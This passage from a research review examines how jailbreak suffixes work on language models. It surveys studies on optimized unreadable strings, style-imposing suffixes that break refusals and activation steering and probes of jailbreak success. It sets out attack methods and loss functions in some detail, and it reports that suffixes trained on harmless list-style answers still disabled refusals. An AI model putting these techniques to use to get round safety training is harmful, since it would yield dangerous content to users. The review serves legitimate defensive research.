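The third row doesn't show why repetition helps, so it needs another control, such as an unrelated, harmless phrase repeated five times. If this control also scored about 60, repetition itself would be responsible, perhaps because it disturbs the model's processing. If it scored about 30, the content of the original phrase would matter, which would fit the idea that repetition gives that content more attention.

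The choice of filler can affect all of these results. A row of full stops is easy for a model to ignore, random characters can look like an attack, and relevant prose may change how the model interprets the request. Researchers should attribute an effect to length only if several kinds of filler give similar results.

### Published comparisons

A limited literature search found no published jailbreak test that used these four versions, including in work on investigator agents. Li and colleagues describe their agents' strategies as human-interpretable, but a phrase that people can understand may still have no effect on the model.

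The closest test uses harmless tasks. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared giving a prompt once with giving it twice, for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Repetition improved performance in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and worsened it in none. On NameIndex, a custom task, it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not improve performance. This corresponds to the third row of the table, without the filler-only version.

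Repetition can therefore have a large effect that length doesn't explain. This may be because each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model processes the start of a prompt without information from the rest. When the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy. The benefit would then come from normal processing rather than from disrupting the model. But the experiment repeated whole prompts and measured correct answers, so repeating a single phrase may not have a similar effect on refusals.

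*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), a study of jailbreaks with very long inputs, compared relevant and random text of various lengths on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random text had much less effect, so length alone can't explain why the attack works. The researchers suggest that the model gives irrelevant text little attention, so this text doesn't draw attention away from the harmful request.

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) filled the input with copies of a single question and answer. This weakened refusal in Llama models even when the question and answer were safe, so the attack needed neither varied nor harmful examples. But the paper compared repeated examples only with varied examples that also filled the input. It didn't test one example plus neutral filler, so its results can't separate the effect of repetition from that of length.

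## Whether unreadable strings carry meaning for the model

Unreadable prompts often contain a few key tokens that change the output in a way that fits the tokens' meaning. The prompt as a whole could still be meaningless to the model if it only triggers one particular output. Researchers have studied this mostly with harmless text, where refusals don't complicate the results.

Suppose a string of fragments makes a model write "The meeting is on Tuesday". The string may only trigger those words. But if the model can also use it to answer whether the meeting falls on a weekend, a question not used in the search, the string holds information about the meeting. Success on new tasks is therefore better evidence of meaning than producing a chosen output.

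### Unreadable imitations of readable prompts

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues searched for unreadable prompts that do the same job as a given readable one. They took a readable prompt p*, had Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to it, and looked for a prompt p that would lead to the same responses. They measured the mismatch between the two prompts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here compares how probable the responses are after p* and after p. Only the second probability depends on p, so they could reduce the divergence by minimizing

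L(p) = −Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | p)

over the 100 responses. A jailbreak search with GCG minimizes the same kind of loss for one fixed opening. Here, a single short prompt has to make a hundred different responses likely, which is harder for a string that only triggers one sentence.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string of fragments containing "of stars", with a divergence of 4.4. Given the same responses, GPT-4 reconstructed the prompt as "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The unreadable string was closer to the original in effect, though not necessarily in meaning. Divergence also depends on details of wording, so a good paraphrase can have a high divergence if it leads the model to start its answer differently.

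Across 100 prompts, the search did better than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. Melamed and colleagues also gave Vicuna's imitations to other chat models, where 75 of 100 got the top rating for answering the original prompt on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. All of these imitations came from searches that started with GPT-4's readable guess, and some still contain phrases such as "aerate soil", so the other models may have identified the task from what was left of the guess.

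Melamed and colleagues repeated the search for imitations without the roughly 15,000 tokens that never occurred in a large sample of English. The new imitations had fewer odd characters and matched the original prompts about as well as before. The odd tokens in a finished imitation still matter, though, since replacing tokens harmed the imitations more than it harmed the readable prompts.

### Different activations, same answer

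In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) asked whether a model processes unreadable prompts the same way as readable ones. They had OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, two small models without instruction training, retrieve facts such as the continent a place belongs to. On OPT-1.3b, five-token prompts from AutoPrompt averaged 46.1% accuracy, compared with 28.8% for prompts written by people. One of the better prompts for continents contained "Antarctica" among unrelated fragments.

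The researchers then compared which units became active in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has brought in information from other tokens. They tested readable prompts, AutoPrompt prompts, and prompts made of raw vectors that correspond to no tokens. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. Units typical of readable prompts responded mostly to ordinary English words, while many typical of AutoPrompt prompts responded to programming terms and symbols. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that only natural language uses a "genuinely linguistic circuit". But just four units per model met their criteria for being typical of AutoPrompt prompts, and on the larger model those units also responded to many regular words.

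A prompt that activates different units in the model can still carry meaning, just as people can read the same word in print or in Braille. The researchers' correlations support this. Among readable prompts on OPT-1.3b, those that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60. Between readable and AutoPrompt prompts, the correlation was only 0.13, so the number of units two prompts shared had little to do with whether they produced the same answer.

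Kervadec and colleagues also ran AutoPrompt on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random, untrained weights. The resulting prompts had 0% accuracy in nearly all cases, so effective prompts depend on something the model acquires in training. These prompts still may not use a feature, because training can also create accidental weaknesses.

### Gibberish that produces a chosen text

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to find twenty-token strings that make a model write a particular text without any readable request in the prompt. They chose 800 target texts from Wikipedia, news titles, corporate emails and the harmful strings in AdvBench. A string succeeded if the response contained the exact target text.

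| Model | Wikipedia | News titles | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Harmful text was the easiest to elicit from all four models, despite training meant to prevent it. However, the harmful strings and the Wikipedia sentences were also the most predictable texts, and predictability made a large difference. The search succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was a random sequence of tokens. To isolate the effect of harmfulness, researchers would have to match the texts for predictability and length.

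A comparison with readable instructions partly avoids this problem. Cherepanova and Zou measured how improbable each text was, as average negative log-probability per token, after a plain instruction to repeat it and after gibberish. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful texts scored 2.5 after the plain instruction and the three harmless sets scored 1.9 to 2.3. After gibberish, harmful texts scored 0.48 and the harmless sets 0.60 to 1.02. Refusal training seems to have made harmful text less likely after a readable instruction but not after gibberish, which fits their view that safety training doesn't extend well to unusual inputs. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) found on four open models that unreadable input can elicit harmful text without a request, but that such input is harder to find than a suffix.

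The strings had about the same perplexity as random tokens, but they weren't entirely random. On average, about two of the twenty tokens came from the target text, though strings with more of these tokens weren't significantly more successful. Some other tokens were related to the text's source. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "ipedia", which never appear in the sentences themselves, and some strings for news titles contained "news" or "title".

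In one example, the target was a headline about a closed building at Manchester Airport, and the string happened to contain "Liverpool Gazette". Llama-2-7B-Chat reproduced the headline, continued the story and attributed it to the Liverpool Gazette. The search had rewarded only the headline, so the model was using part of the string as information. Another string failed to make Vicuna-7B produce a sentence about a Russian pop group's album called "Moskva", but the model wrote about an album of that name by another Russian band, so the string conveyed the topic without the details.

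Small edits broke most of the strings. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the successful strings fail, and changing two or more tokens made over 90% fail. Moving at least four tokens to new positions disabled over 95%. Removing the punctuation from strings for the Llama models disabled 97% of them.

The test required the model to produce the exact text, so this fragility may not mean that the strings are arbitrary triggers. Even a readable instruction to repeat a sentence would fail if someone deleted a word from the sentence. Some of the edited strings may still have conveyed the topic. When Cherepanova and Zou counted close matches as successes for the unedited strings, Vicuna-7B's success rate on Wikipedia sentences rose from 66% to 80%. They didn't report close matches for the edited strings.

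### Strings that models can translate back

A more direct test of meaning comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for unreadable versions of readable texts, then asked models questions about the content. Given a readable text S, the search looks for a string x that maximizes

Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

where M ranges over the models used in the search and t over reconstruction tasks, such as translating the string into natural language. A string scores well if the models are likely to recover S from it.

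The search starts from the words of S in random order, with exclamation marks inserted among them. As in GCG, it uses gradients to propose single-token changes, here computed separately on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. It then converts every candidate back into text, scores it on both models and keeps the best. The models can therefore have different tokenizers, and the string has to work as text rather than as one exact token sequence.

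Duan and colleagues tested the strings on two sets of questions. SynContextQA has 100 short texts about invented companies and people, so models can't answer from memory. SimGSM8K has 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For each question, the model received the unreadable version of the text followed by a readable question. The table gives average accuracy for the five models not used in the search: Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.

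| Test | Original text | Shuffled words with exclamation marks | Optimized string |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynContextQA | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| SimGSM8K | 88% | 27% | 54% |

With the optimized strings, the models recovered 82.0% of their original accuracy on SynContextQA and 61.6% on SimGSM8K. The questions weren't part of the search, so the strings do more than trigger one output. The strings also work on other models, so it is unlikely that they only exploit a quirk of the two search models. Llama-3-70B solved 75% of the SimGSM8K problems from the strings, while Vicuna-7B solved only 20%, even though the search used Vicuna.

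The 61.6% figure depends somewhat on the format. Llama-3-8B solved only 58% of the original problems, so its 50% on the strings looks like an almost complete recovery. When the text and the question were in separate conversation turns, the same model scored 77% on the original problems and 40% on the strings. Across the five models, recovery on SimGSM8K fell to about 55% in this format.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models can learn from the strings. They used LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and had GPT-4 shorten the instructions because many were too long for the search. They then fine-tuned three base models on unreadable versions of the instructions, with the answers left readable. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge the responses, these models won 49.71% of the time on average against models fine-tuned on the readable instructions,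 where 50% would mean equal quality. The win rates were 49.78% for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B.

A model can learn a lot from readable answers even when the instructions are useless, so Duan and colleagues also trained models with random or empty instructions. On MixEval, a mixture of question-answering tests, Llama-3-70B scored 76.0% after training on readable instructions and 74.8% after training on the unreadable strings. It scored 62.7% with random instructions and 63.1% with empty ones. The strings must therefore have contained some information about which instruction each answer belonged to. The difference was smaller on Gemma-2-9B, which scored 60.5% with the strings and 58.2% with empty instructions.

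### The keyword objection

The strings may succeed simply because they keep the important words of the original. In one example, the original text is "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", and the string still contains "EcoGardens", "launched" and "initiative". One question asks which company launched the initiative, and a model can answer it by picking out the only company name, without understanding anything else.

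Duan and colleagues recognized this risk and added SimGSM8K because its answers don't appear in the text. But its unreadable strings also keep important words. One problem includes the text "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms". The unreadable version keeps all three numbers along with "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar" and "arms". A capable model could guess how these fit together, especially when the question is readable.

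The obvious test would be to take a finished string, delete everything except the words from the original, and ask the same questions. Duan and colleagues print two strings reduced in this way, but report no accuracy for them. Three of their other results bear on the objection:

- The shuffled texts contain every word of the original, yet the optimized strings led to more correct answers by 26 percentage points on SynContextQA and 28 on SimGSM8K. Having the keywords somewhere in the text is therefore not enough. But the search may have helped by putting the same keywords in a better order or by removing distracting exclamation marks.
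- In another control, they kept only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the original tokens. Even with 70%, four models solved just 12% to 25% of the SimGSM8K problems, compared with 41% to 75% for the optimized strings. However, this method sometimes deleted numbers that the model needed. The shortened starfish problem lacks the 14, so no reader could work out that there are 7 × 5 + 14 = 49 arms. The optimized string kept the 14, which gave it an unfair advantage.
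- When they barred the search from using the original tokens, performance was much worse. They give no figures for this. The strings probably depend heavily on the original words, although the restriction may also have made good strings harder to find.

Some meaning survives without the original words. The EcoGardens string replaces "new" with the French "nouvelles" and "packaging" with "packstoff", a German word for packaging material. But these are still keywords that someone who knows French and German could read.

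The fine-tuning results don't resolve the objection either, because Duan and colleagues didn't train models on shuffled or keyword-only instructions. Their paper's title echoes the work of Ilyas and colleagues on images. In the fixed-rule version of the image experiment, the visible content pointed to the wrong label, so it couldn't explain what the new classifier learned. The readable words in the unreadable instructions, however, point to the right answer. A closer equivalent would use strings whose readable words suggest one topic while the whole string conveys another.

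Duan and colleagues accept that keywords matter. When they removed tokens one at a time, removing words from the original usually caused the largest change in the model's final layer. They conclude that models filter out noise, extract keywords and identify how they relate to each other. NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read*, an article from the university where several of the researchers work, goes further, describing this as understanding "far beyond keyword spotting".

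The evidence from inside the models is too weak to show that unreadable strings carry meaning for them. In one analysis, the internal representations of the unreadable and readable versions became more similar as the model processed the question that followed. But these models process text from left to right, so a question can't change their representations of earlier text. The similarity presumably grew because both inputs now ended in the same words, which would happen even if the unreadable string carried no meaning for the model. In another analysis, a tool trained on ordinary sentences extracted a grammatical tree from the EcoGardens string, and part of the tree made sense. But the tool produces a tree for any input, so the sensible part could be a coincidence.

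The optimized strings carry information that models can use for new tasks. Much of it probably comes from the surviving keywords, and these experiments don't show how much the remaining tokens contribute.

Newer models can also extract meaning from text that people struggle to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) instructed models to compress documents into symbols, abbreviations and words from several languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered most questions about the compressed passages correctly, while human readers' accuracy fell. The compressed texts had at least 14 times the perplexity of the originals under the base models tested. Accuracy also depended on which model had compressed the text. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92.5% of one set of questions from its own compressed text, but 70.6% from text compressed by a Kimi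 model. These results don't show that current models can read the output of a search algorithm, because the compressed texts were written to preserve meaning.

### Why jailbreak suffixes may be different

Even if every token in Duan and colleagues' strings carried meaning, a jailbreak suffix might carry none. Their search kept strings from which a model could reconstruct a given text, so it selected for information about that text. GCG selects only for suffixes that make the model begin its reply by agreeing, so a suffix can succeed without conveying any content.

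Another difference is that Duan and colleagues started from the words of the original text, many of which survived. A GCG suffix usually starts from repeated punctuation, so it has no keywords to preserve. Cherepanova and Zou's strings also started from punctuation, but they had to make the model produce a whole text without a readable request. Related words were therefore useful in those strings. A suffix needs them less because it is attached to a readable request.

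If a suffix carries meaning, the meaning more likely concerns how to respond than what to write about, and some suffixes do seem to impose a response style. Researchers could test this by taking a harmless suffix that makes a model answer in French, asking the model to translate it into plain English, and using the translation in its place. If the translation was "answer in French" and had the same effect on new questions, the suffix would probably be working as an instruction. A failed translation would be harder to interpret, because a model may respond consistently to a pattern it can't describe.

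## The case that jailbreak suffixes are features and the case that they are bugs

*Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2024) makes the most direct case that jailbreak suffixes are features. It uses "feature" to mean a style or format that one suffix brings out in answers to many different requests, a looser definition than the one for image classifiers. On this view, if the style leaves no room for a refusal, the suffix will work as a jailbreak through something the model learned for ordinary use.

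### Suffixes learned from harmless answers

Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers for training models. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat rewrite the answers as one set in verse and another in numbered points, and had GPT-4 filter out any that were harmful or poor. In the numbered set, the answer to a question about the primary colours began "1. The first primary color is red."

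They then searched for one suffix that would make a model give the rewritten answers. For N requests p₁ to p_N with answers t₁ to t_N, the search minimizes

L(e) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | pᵢ + e)

where pᵢ + e is the request followed by the suffix e. Unlike in a GCG search, every request and answer here is harmless, so the search never rewards a suffix for preventing a refusal. One short suffix can't store the content of 1,000 answers either, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to bring out what the answers have in common.

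The suffixes came in two forms. The first was text made of ordinary tokens. A model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) before processing it, and the researchers made the second form by adjusting these numbers directly. The resulting vectors don't match any token, so nobody could type them into a chatbot.

For each style and form, Zhao and colleagues kept the suffix that had the lowest loss. They added it to 500 harmless requests to see how often the answer had the intended style, and to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to see how often the model complied. The table gives the results as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. People who checked the styles got similar figures.

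| Model and form of suffix | Verse: style imposed | Verse: harmful requests answered | Points: style imposed | Points: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, text | 88.4% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, vectors | 96.4% | 3.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, vectors | 85.4% | 5.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Mistral-7B, text | 77.0% | 66.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Mistral-7B, vectors | 94.4% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
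| Vicuna-7B, vectors | 95.6% | 91.8% | 97.8% | 98.4% |

The most important result is in the first row. Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers without a suffix in Zhao and colleagues' tests. With the text suffix for numbered points, it answered about 350 of the 520 harmful requests, even though the search for that suffix had used only harmless data. A suffix can therefore break refusals as a side effect of imposing a style.

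The verse suffix imposed its style just as reliably but broke no refusals. So carrying a feature isn't enough for a suffix to break refusals, and something about numbered points must matter. The difference probably comes from the styles rather than the two particular suffixes. There was only one suffix per style, but the same difference appears with vectors on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning models on harmless answers in one strong style also weakened refusals, including GPT-4o's, and numbered points again weakened them far more than verse did.

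The Mistral results are harder to interpret because the paper gives no success rate for that model without a suffix. In Vega and colleagues' experiments, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 answered 65.3% of unchanged harmful requests. Those experiments used different requests and a different judge, but the 66.8% success rate with the verse suffix may be close to Mistral's rate without one.

### Why numbered points might succeed where verse fails

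Zhao and colleagues say the contrast arises because the suffix for numbered points influences the model more strongly, which mostly restates the result. Their materials suggest some more specific explanations.

One possible explanation is that the suffix controls the first few characters of the response. If every training answer starts with "1.", the suffix can lower the loss by making the model start that way, whatever the request. A response that has begun a numbered list is already past the point where refusals usually start, much like one that has begun with "Sure". Verse has no fixed opening, and the model can write a refusal in verse. If this explanation is right, the numbered-list suffix forces the start of the response, as a GCG suffix does, and the list format matters only because its first token is predictable. Researchers could check this by training a suffix on harmless list answers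 that each begin with a different introductory sentence. If that suffix still produced lists but no longer broke refusals, the opening would be the likely cause.

The instructions for rewriting the answers offer another explanation. The verse template specifies couplets or four-line stanzas and a lyrical tone. The numbered-points template also requires step-by-step instructions whenever a request concerns a process. The suffix could therefore elicit instructions as well as a format. Many harmful test requests ask how to do something, so eliciting instructions might matter more than the numbering.

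If the format itself breaks refusals, a plain request for the same format should break them too. Zhao and colleagues didn't run this control. The nearest evidence is in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), which tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. One type, a readable instruction to answer only in JSON (a format for structured data), succeeded less than 20% of the time on Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 93.6% for Zhao and colleagues' vectors on Llama-3-8B. JSON isn't the same as numbered points, and the studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the vectors do more than ask for a format.

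### Styles in suffixes learned from harmful answers

The first experiment showed that a feature can act as a jailbreak, but showing that jailbreak suffixes are features requires starting from a jailbreak and finding the feature in it. Zhao and colleagues tried this by running the same search on 1,000 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers. On Llama-2-7B, their best text suffix succeeded on 77.8% of AdvBench, about the same as the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes (76.7%). Their best vector suffix succeeded on all of it.

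They then added the suffixes to harmless requests and read the responses, looking for a consistent style. One vector suffix made the model write answers as programs in BASIC, an old programming language, so that tips for staying healthy came out as numbered lines of code. Another made it repeat phrases. These styles appeared in between 54% and 63% of the responses to harmless requests, and with each suffix the model answered about 90% of harmful requests. A text suffix made Llama-2-7B produce bullet points 78.6% of the time.

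These are real regularities. The BASIC style is especially strong evidence because a model would hardly ever write health tips that way by default. Bullet points are weaker evidence because a model asked for three tips is likely to write a list anyway, and the paper doesn't report how often the model uses bullet points without the suffix.

Some of the styles may also come from the search itself. It optimized the suffixes to reproduce whole answers, which favored suffixes that imitated any style the harmful answers shared. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the bullet points arose this way, since many harmful requests call for step-by-step instructions. GCG optimizes only for the opening of an answer, so it is less likely to pick up the answer's style. A style that comes from the target answers might still help a suffix work, but finding it in these suffixes is weak evidence about the ones GCG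 produces.

Repetitive answers can also be a symptom of disrupted processing. In one printed example that may show this, the model introduces its health tips twice and then writes "Stay is to drink plenty of water." Repetition counts as a feature under Zhao and colleagues' definition, but the same responses fit the view that the suffix exploits an arbitrary weakness.

Another suffix from the same paper gives a reason to doubt that the visible style causes the jailbreaks. On Llama-2-7B, a vector suffix associated with story-telling got answers to 93.5% of harmful requests, but turned only 28.6% of the answers to harmless requests into stories. If the style were necessary, nearly all the successful jailbreaks should be stories, but the paper doesn't report how many were. Stories could be more common in answers to harmful requests, but the style could also be an occasional side effect of whatever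 prevents the refusal.

A direct test would keep the suffix but remove the style it produces. Researchers could add an instruction to answer in a single ordinary paragraph, after checking that this instruction doesn't itself affect refusals. If the suffix still prevented refusals without the bullet points or BASIC lines, the style would be a by-product. If the model started refusing again, the case that the style is what prevents refusals would be much stronger.

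Zhao and colleagues also admit that some of their suffixes produced no visible style, and comment that such a suffix may contain no feature or one they failed to recognize. The second possibility is reasonable, since a model may respond to patterns that people don't notice. But if any suffix without a visible feature can be explained by an invisible one, no result could count against the hypothesis. The researchers don't report how many suffixes they examined or what share had a recognizable style, so readers can't tell from the examples whether styles are typical.

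The most obvious missing experiment is to run the same test on finished GCG suffixes. One suffix wouldn't be enough, because *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that some GCG suffixes work on many more unseen requests than others. The suffixes that work most widely might impose a style, while the rest each exploit quirks of a single request.

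### What correlated hidden states can show

Zhao and colleagues offer another argument, based on a model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes the first token of its response. They recorded this vector for the request alone, the suffix alone, and the two together. They then used the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, to test whether the vector for the combined input was more similar to the request's vector or the suffix's.

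| Suffix | Correlation with request alone | Correlation with suffix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GCG, optimized for one request | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Verse (vectors) | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Numbered points (vectors) | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| BASIC style (vectors) | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Repetition (vectors) | 0.30 | 0.89 |

A suffix tends to work when the combined state resembles the state for the suffix, but does little to prevent refusals when the combined state resembles the state for the request, as with the exclamation marks and the verse suffix. Zhao and colleagues conclude that successful suffixes override the request.

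But the final hidden state largely determines the first token. If a suffix makes the model start with "1." both with and without a request, the two states have to be similar in whatever ways lead to that token. The correlation would then be high however the suffix worked, even if it exploited an arbitrary weakness, so it measures the model's behaviour a second time without explaining it.

Correlations between hidden states can also mislead because a few very large numbers can dominate them. The vectors (1, 2, 3, 100) and (3, 2, 1, 100) have a correlation of 0.999, although their first three entries are in reverse order. Hidden states often contain a few entries much larger than the rest, so two states with a correlation of 0.8 can still differ in many other entries.

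To establish a cause, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the response changes.

### Bugs that induce features

*Between the Bars*, a paper from two NeurIPS 2024 workshops, describes experiments of that kind and takes a different view, calling suffixes found with gradients "bugs" that induce "features". On this view, the text of the suffix is very unlike anything the model saw in training, but it produces an orderly change inside the model.

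The evidence that jailbreak suffixes are bugs comes from comparing them with control strings of similar meaning. According to one reader's published notes on *Between the Bars*, the controls replaced each token of a suffix with its nearest neighbour among the model's token vectors, and the real suffixes were much less predictable to the model than these controls. The evidence that they are features is that an algorithm without access to the labels could separate the model's activations for jailbreaks from those for controls. *Between the Bars* also reports using this difference to make a model more or less susceptible to jailbreaks, and to get harmful answers to harmful requests without any suffix.

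The workshop abstracts include no model names or figures, so these findings are hard to weigh, though the reasoning is easier to assess. The suffixes' improbability may not be why they work, since the search doesn't select for fluent text and Thompson and Sklar's much more fluent attacks also worked. Separable activations are unsurprising, because the activations must differ somewhere if one group of inputs leads to compliance and the other to refusal.

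One version of the abstract adds that the attacks are similar in meaning to the outputs they induce. This complicates the case that they are bugs, because a string related in meaning to the output may work partly through associations the model has learned. Cherepanova and Zou's gibberish strings are a similar case, since they contained fragments of their target texts.

The steering result carries more weight because it involves an intervention, and Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery report a fuller version of it. For each type of jailbreak, they compared the model's activations on a request with and without the jailbreak. They took the difference at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer, and averaged it over 282 requests:

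v = (1/282) Σᵢ [a(request i with jailbreak) − a(request i alone)]

This average is the jailbreak vector. They then subtracted the vector from the residual stream at every token in examples where a jailbreak had succeeded. If the vector captures what that jailbreak does, subtracting it should bring the refusal back. They also subtracted one jailbreak type's vector while the model was responding to a different type.

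Subtracting the vector from GCG suffixes stopped every jailbreak that had worked on Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B and Qwen1.5 14B Chat, including readable ones such as role-play and fake Wikipedia articles. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 57% to 66% of the jailbreaks working. The changes that GCG suffixes cause in these older models therefore overlap with those that readable jailbreaks cause.

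This supports the second half of "bugs that induce features", but only in a limited sense. A successful jailbreak ends in a fluent, compliant answer, so the model must at some point enter a state that can produce one. If a string of random fragments made a model answer in French, it would probably produce activations like those from a readable instruction to answer in French, but the string might still produce them by accident.

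"Feature" can describe either the input text or the internal state it produces. Zhao and colleagues argue that the suffix itself represents a feature, while *Between the Bars* applies the word to the change inside the model. The two accounts can agree about the internal state but differ on how the suffix produces it. These experiments don't settle that disagreement because they don't test whether the suffix's tokens normally push the model toward that state, as they might if similar tokens appear before compliant or formatted answers in ordinary text.

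### One jailbreak feature or many

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether all jailbreaks rely on a single feature and concluded that they don't. If they did, developers could look for that feature in any prompt, and it wouldn't matter much whether a person or a search algorithm had written the prompt.

They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and also tested the unchanged requests, for 10,800 attempts in all. The targets were the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Most of the methods are hand-written templates or simple encodings. GCG appears only in the results for Gemma, so the study is better evidence about jailbreaks in general than about machine-made suffixes.

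For each model, Kirch and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether an attempt will succeed. The simplest is linear. Given the activations x at the last token of the prompt, it computes

ŷ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + w₀)))

and predicts success if ŷ is above one half. Training sets the weights w and w₀. Two other types of probe could also pick up non-linear patterns. When the test attempts used the same methods as the training attempts, the probes were right 70% to 89% of the time, on data where guessing would give 50%. The model's activations therefore contain information about whether a jailbreak will succeed before it has written a word.

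Kirch and colleagues then trained the probes without one jailbreak method and tested them on it, repeating this for the most successful methods. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models but stayed between 74% and 79% on Ministral, which had little or no safety training. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features.

Poor transfer counts against a single feature that a simple probe can read from any prompt. It is weaker evidence that no shared feature exists, because a probe can do well without detecting why jailbreaks succeed. Success rates varied widely between methods: on Llama 3.1 8B, the best reached 40% and the median was 4%. A probe could score well by identifying which method produced a prompt and using that method's success rate as its prediction. Such a probe would transfer poorly to a new method even if all the methods relied on the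 same feature.

The accuracy figures have another weakness. Each left-out set seems to contain all 300 requests, and most jailbreak attempts failed. On Llama 3.2 3B, no method succeeded on more than 14% of requests, so always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time. The probes averaged 55% to 64%, so they must have predicted far too many successes, perhaps because half of their training examples were successes.

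A probe can make this mistake and still track the right feature. Suppose a new method succeeds on 30 of 300 requests, and the probe scores all 30 higher than any of the failures. If its cutoff is so low that it predicts 200 successes, it correctly classifies the 30 successes but only 100 of the 270 failures. Its accuracy is 130/300, or 43%, despite a perfect ranking. A fairer measure would be how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure.

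Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to alter the models' activations, keeping only changes that barely affected scores on a general knowledge test. On 100 plain harmful requests, the models complied 21.0% of the time on average. Pushing the activations towards what a non-linear probe associated with success raised this to 41.0%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 4.8%. With the linear probe, the rates were 27.8% and 15.2%. The probes had therefore picked up something that influences compliance. But they were trained on all the methods together, so these interventions can't show that each method has its own feature. If anything, the results fit a shared component, since one probe could change the response to plain requests.

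Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that different jailbreaks may share a mechanism. The only model both studies tested is Llama 3.2 3B. On that model, subtracting a jailbreak vector reduced the success rate of previously successful jailbreaks to between 9% and 18% on average, compared with 57% for a random vector. The test used only 50 examples from three types of jailbreak, but the vectors worked across types on a model where Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred poorly.

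The results are compatible if different jailbreaks begin by affecting the model in different ways but end up weakening the same internal signal. Misspelled words, a fake encyclopedia article and a GCG suffix have little in common as text, so a probe trained on some of them may not detect the others. Subtracting a jailbreak vector might still bring back refusals by restoring the shared signal, without undoing the earlier steps that differ between methods.

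Subtracting jailbreak vectors also lowered Qwen1.5's score on the same general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points, so the intervention affected more than the jailbreak. When Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery removed the part of the vectors that represents how harmful a request seems, the remaining vectors were much less effective on most models but still did better than random ones. Even the effect that jailbreaks share may therefore involve several features.

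A better test for GCG suffixes would be to train a probe only on readable jailbreaks, then try it on many suffixes from independent searches, with equal numbers of successes and failures. If the probe ranked the successful suffixes higher than the failed ones, the successful suffixes would share something with readable jailbreaks that predicts success. If it didn't, but a probe trained on some GCG suffixes could predict which others succeed, the suffixes would seem to work through a different mechanism.

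## What a suffix changes inside the model

Jailbreaks that look nothing alike may weaken the same internal signal. Researchers have partly worked out how suffixes do this. They recorded what the added tokens change inside the model, then blocked or copied those changes to see whether the response changed too.

### The route from suffix to response

A chat template wraps each message in fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. In a suffix attack, the model receives the request, then the suffix, then the closing template tokens. It computes the first token of its response at the position of the last template token.

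Each layer adds an attention output and a feed-forward output to the residual stream, the running total at each position. Only the attention output carries information from one token to another.

A suffix can't change what the model computes at the request's tokens, because the computation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The suffix can affect only the computation at its own tokens, at the template tokens after it, and in the response.

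### The refusal direction

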